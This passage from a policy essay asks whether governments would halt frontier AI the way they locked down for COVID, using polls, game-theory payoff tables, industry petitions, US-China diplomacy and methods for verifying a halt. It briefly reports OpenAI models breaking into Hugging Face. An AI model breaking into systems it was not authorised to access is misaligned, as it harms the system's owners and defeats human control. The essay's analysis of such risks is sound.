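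By November he seemed more open to guardrails. In an interview described in Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he also said he was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards. The change was smaller than it appears, because he had said something similar the day before the "hoax" post.

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, thinks Trump opposes a slowdown to avoid the economic collapse that would follow. 财联社's *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (2026) reports Burry's view that AI construction is the only thing holding up the American economy and that the administration knows it. This applies the argument from size to one president's motives. Trump's stated reason is competition with China, and Furman's simulation suggests the economy would survive. But a president who shared Burry's belief would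 act on it even if it were false.

The formal commitments that followed were voluntary. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. In early December, according to Reuters, the White House said six of the largest AI and technology companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These measures may catch some dangers, but they leave companies free to train any model they like.

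Congress had not passed anything stronger. On the day OpenAI released Astra, two lawmakers introduced the first bill to pause AI development, which Semafor called largely symbolic. By December, members had put forward three proposals that were more serious, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to a halt because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

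### What voters want

Americans were uneasy about AI before the summer of 2026, and that summer's events hardly changed the share who thought it was advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults held this view in February. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% in a late-September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults.

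The polls are not strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents were "not sure", an answer AP-NORC did not report. Excluding them would raise Pew's figure to 75%. Either way, there is no sign that the break-in newly alarmed a large part of the public.

In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both parties (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans) thought AI was developing too fast, and only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling it. About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half considered competing with China that important, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

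People can worry about AI without perceiving an emergency. In a September CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. Most adults in the poll also rated economic growth as highly important.

Surveys that ask other questions find support for more drastic measures. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such measures, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Respondents may accept a pause "until safety is proven" because it sounds like an ordinary product rule, and they may picture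 superintelligence as something very different from next year's chatbot.

Voters seem willing to accept slower progress. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In March 2026, 74% of adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

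A president who ordered a halt would therefore start with considerable sympathy, but few voters are demanding one. That may not be decisive, because present opinion about AI is a poor guide to what a frightened public would accept. In January 2020 there was presumably little demand for lockdowns, yet most Britons supported theirs once the danger was obvious and the government had acted.

### How far alarm went without casualties

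Though AI had caused no casualties, alarm about it led to temporary limits on release, a company's voluntary partial pause, and voluntary promises, but no government forced a halt to training. The American government acted within hours when the measure was narrow and it already had the legal power. Broader measures took much longer. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, whereas Italy went from its first locally transmitted case to a national lockdown in 17 days.

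These events fit poorly with the idea that the public and its leaders would move quickly from indifference to drastic action. Audits and staggered releases fall in the middle ground, which the LessWrong writer expects to be narrow. A defender could reply that most people have never been alarmed enough to test the idea, and the polls support that reply. Yudkowsky and Soares were too pessimistic if they expected indifference again, but they were largely right about the lessons people would draw. Officials and companies treated the summer's events mainly as a cybersecurity problem, which they could address while building more capable models.

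It is harder to say whether the industry's size limited the response. As Burry's account would predict, the government accepted the cost of withdrawing one company's best product but refused a slowdown that might have affected the whole economy. But the response also roughly fits the explanation that governments match their measures to the harm they can see. If that explanation is right, an industry a tenth as large would have been treated similarly after a break-in that killed nobody.

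The fifth premise is therefore well supported for short restrictions on release, but it is still a conjecture for a halt. An AI failure that stopped bank payments or closed hospitals for several days would come much closer to Birkland's definition, because voters and officials would learn of it at the same time and could count the damage. Even then, officials might blame only the model responsible and withdraw it, as they withdrew Fable, while companies kept training its successors.

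## Does competition between states break the comparison?

A government that locked down in 2020 protected its own hospitals whether or not other countries did the same, but one that halts frontier AI alone may let a rival train the next model first. The lockdown argument's sixth premise is that no such difference between the two cases would keep a government from acting, yet President Trump gives competition with China as his reason for refusing even a slowdown.

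### Payoffs for a lockdown and for a halt

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple way to compare the two decisions. Each table below shows how good an outcome is for one state, using invented numbers in which higher is better. For a lockdown, they might look like this:

| | Others lock down | Others stay open |
|---|---|---|
| This state locks down | 3 | 2 |
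| This state stays open | 1 | 0 |

This state gains 2 points by locking down, whatever other countries do. It gains another point if they lock down too, because fewer infected travelers arrive. Governments could therefore act in March 2020 without a treaty, although many copied their neighbors. Leaders in Sweden and Japan presumably saw different payoffs, since they expected voluntary distancing to prevent many of the infections that a lockdown would.

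A halt of AI looks very different to a leader who sees AI as a race with a prize for the winner:

| AI as a race | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state halts | 3 | 0 |
| This state races | 4 | 1 |

Each state gets 1 point more from racing than from halting, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A leader with these payoffs would want to break a joint halt even if the rival was certain to keep it. Rivalry helped stop American car production in 1942 because the steel could go into weapons, but here the states are competing over the product itself.

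Now suppose that a state that built a dangerous AI would suffer from it along with everyone else. Winning the race is then worth less than a joint halt:

| AI as a shared danger | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state halts | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 1 |

Each state now does better by matching its rival's choice to halt or race. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. If p is the probability that the rival halts, halting has an expected payoff of 4p and racing has an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p), so halting is better when p is above one half. With the race payoffs, halting is never the better choice, whatever the value of p.

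Which of these tables applies depends on how dangerous leaders believe racing is. Suppose a leader facing the race payoffs thinks that if anyone races, there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which every state would lose 20 points. Each state's expected payoff then falls by 2 points in every outcome where anyone races. A joint halt is still worth 3, but racing alone falls to 2, racing together to −1 and halting alone to −2, which puts the four outcomes in the same order as in the shared-danger table. The order changes from that of the race table once the leader puts the chance of disaster above 5%. Two leaders who read the same intelligence reports could therefore disagree about whether to halt because one puts the chance at 2% and the other at 10%.

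If a second state in the race raised the chance of disaster from 10% to more than 15%, a state would be better off halting even if its rival continued. But most people who fear AI seem to think a rival's model would be about as dangerous to them as their own, in which case a state that halted alone would give up the prize and still face most of the danger.

Some people want to slow AI for domestic reasons. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), a LessWrong post meant partly for them, lists job losses and data centers' electricity use among their concerns. A state that stopped building data centers to save electricity would get that benefit whatever its rivals did, as a state that locked down did. Jobs are harder to protect this way, because a better foreign model could replace the same workers unless the government also blocked it.

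### What AI companies and their staff have asked for

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. They did not yet ask any company to slow down (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The petition describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (full text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 2026).

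The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition. Most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz quotes one rough count that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google and DeepMind's had signed by that evening.

On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to explicitly call for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios. It disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

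Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, but the petition fits the shared-danger payoffs equally well. In both tables, halting alone is the worst outcome and a joint halt is better than a joint race. They differ on whether a company would keep training if all its rivals stopped, which the petition doesn't address. Some signers seem to have had the shared danger in mind, including Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who feared a race in which "no nation will win, and we will all lose together".

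Competition between companies in the same country is easier to handle than competition between states, because a government can stop all the companies at once. A restaurant that closed voluntarily in 2020 risked losing customers to the one next door, but an order closing both removed that risk. AI companies may even need such an order, since antitrust law could prevent them from agreeing among themselves to slow down. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws nonetheless urged the companies, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), to agree immediately on a joint framework for pacing development. But no authority can order both the United States and China to stop.

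In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for the others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

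Amodei also wanted to keep the American lead. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked Washington in his essay not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers outside China.

Amodei therefore treats AI as both a danger to whoever builds it and a race that the United States must win. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but sees a contradiction in holding both views. He asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race, and doubts that the industry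 should regulate itself. A leading company could benefit from a slowdown that keeps everyone in their present order, but that doesn't make the slowdown a bad idea.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. If he means it, a strong enough belief in the danger would outweigh competition even for a company acting alone. But the promise is easy for him to make because he believes AI can be built safely.

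### The American and Chinese governments

President Trump's public remarks fit the race payoffs. The day after Amodei's September essay appeared, he said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called for cooperation but condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei thought chip restrictions would make a slowdown safe for America, but Beijing saw them as an attempt to hold China back.

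Less than two weeks later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) that the next round would take place in November. Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit either country's AI training.

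Trump and Xi met again at a summit in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement concerns military use of AI and leaves both countries free to build more capable models.

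Xi's statements seem closer to the shared-danger payoffs, but they are weak evidence of what he believes, because a country that is behind benefits when the country ahead slows down, whether or not AI endangers everyone. Even if he believes that it does, he has reason to race as long as he expects Trump to. One president with the race payoffs is therefore enough to keep both countries racing.

Chinese developers are not far behind. Their models are often cheaper to use than advanced American ones and by some measures just as capable, according to Castillo and Chan. Axios reported in July that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were closing the gap. But these comparisons cover only released models. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased research system more capable than anything the company sold, so the true American lead could be larger.

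### What a verified halt would need

In a verified halt, several states stop and each can check that the others comply. Checking could raise p above one half for leaders who see a shared danger. It could also keep leaders with the race payoffs from cheating. Suppose the numbers in the race table are points per year, and that a state that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival finds out and resumes training, then 1 a year. If the halt would have lasted T years and the cheating stays secret for d years, cheating pays only if

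4d + (T − d) > 3T, or d > 2T / 3.

In a three-year halt, a cheater would have to stay hidden for more than two years. That estimate is too optimistic if a few months of secret training could produce a decisive advantage, because the cheater would then not care what happened afterward. Barnett thinks states would also have to threaten consequences for violations, including military force in extreme cases.

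Lockdowns did not require countries to inspect one another, because France's lockdown reduced infections in France whether or not Spain was enforcing its own.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how states could check compliance with a halt, starting with locating the chips. Secret data centers are hard to find, so inspectors would track chips from the few factories that make them, count them on arrival and install cameras to make sure they stayed. Future chips could also be located if they answered signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

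Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. A data center could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could rerun samples of it in a facility that both sides trusted. They could also limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a model that answers questions in text sends out very little. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely with one another but allow very little data in or out of the group, so that the chips would be nearly useless for a large training run. A secure processor attached to each chip could also record or restrict its work.

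| Method | Readiness, as estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Visits, counts and cameras | Available immediately, if states grant access |
| Limits on connections between chips | Probably minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Probably under two years for one design |
| Chips that report their location | Probably need better protection against tampering |
| Rerunning samples of work | Difficult, since both sides must trust the facility |

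Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed them very soon. Most verification methods require years of research, but inspectors with enough physical access could often do without the missing technology. Monitoring technology was still at the prototype stage in 2026, two years after those estimates.

Cheaters could hide a training run by spreading it over many data centers of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites. Better training methods also keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years. A long halt would therefore have to limit research too, and inspectors would have to interview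 researchers about their work. But few people can advance the frontier, so rivals might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret program.

Military sites may be the hardest to inspect. A halt that exempted defense projects, as lockdown orders did in 2020, would leave each side guessing what the other was training there. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating those treaties. Missiles are easy to recognize, but the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one.

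The estimates in the table assume substantial political will, meaning committed support from decision-makers. American leaders had that kind of will after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when Congress created a federal agency for airport security within ten weeks. Because the estimates assume such will, they can't be evidence that governments would have it. A verified halt would also require it from the US and Chinese governments at the same time, while a lockdown required it from only one government.

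### Halting first and negotiating from a lead

Some people who think a halt is feasible reply that a state could stop its own companies within days, without waiting for a treaty, and negotiate while it still led. The American government took Anthropic's newest models off the market in one evening in June 2026, so the speed is plausible. Scher and Thiergart also give the idea some support, writing that if strict export controls and very strong security preserved the American lead, the United States could control frontier AI through domestic rules alone, at least in the short term.

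How long that would last depends on the size of the lead. A six-month lead, for example, would be gone in about six months if Chinese developers kept up their pace. Arms control usually takes much longer. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the START talks in 1982 and signed the first treaty in 1991. Fear can speed up negotiations, though. Less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground, where they could not agree on inspections. A quick AI treaty might likewise cover only what each side could check from outside, such as very large data centers that satellites can see.

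The United States would also keep its advantage in chips during a halt. Most of the world's AI chips are in American data centers, according to Barnett, and they would still be there if the talks failed. American companies could then resume training and might well regain the lead. The payoff of 0 for halting alone makes sense for a state that stops for years, but a state that announced a 90-day halt would lose much less.

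A short halt might also change what Chinese leaders expect. If they see AI as a shared danger, they would halt only if they thought the United States probably would too, and seeing it stop its own best companies would be better evidence of that than any speech. But if they see AI as a race, they would prolong the talks while they caught up.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. This is a problem for Amodei's plan. Export controls slow China, which makes it safer for America to slow down first, but they also give China reason to think that any agreement would lock in the American lead.

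The sixth premise is therefore plausible for a halt of a few months by a state that is ahead, has most of the chips and fears its own models. For a halt of several years, the premise probably holds only if the main rival halts too.
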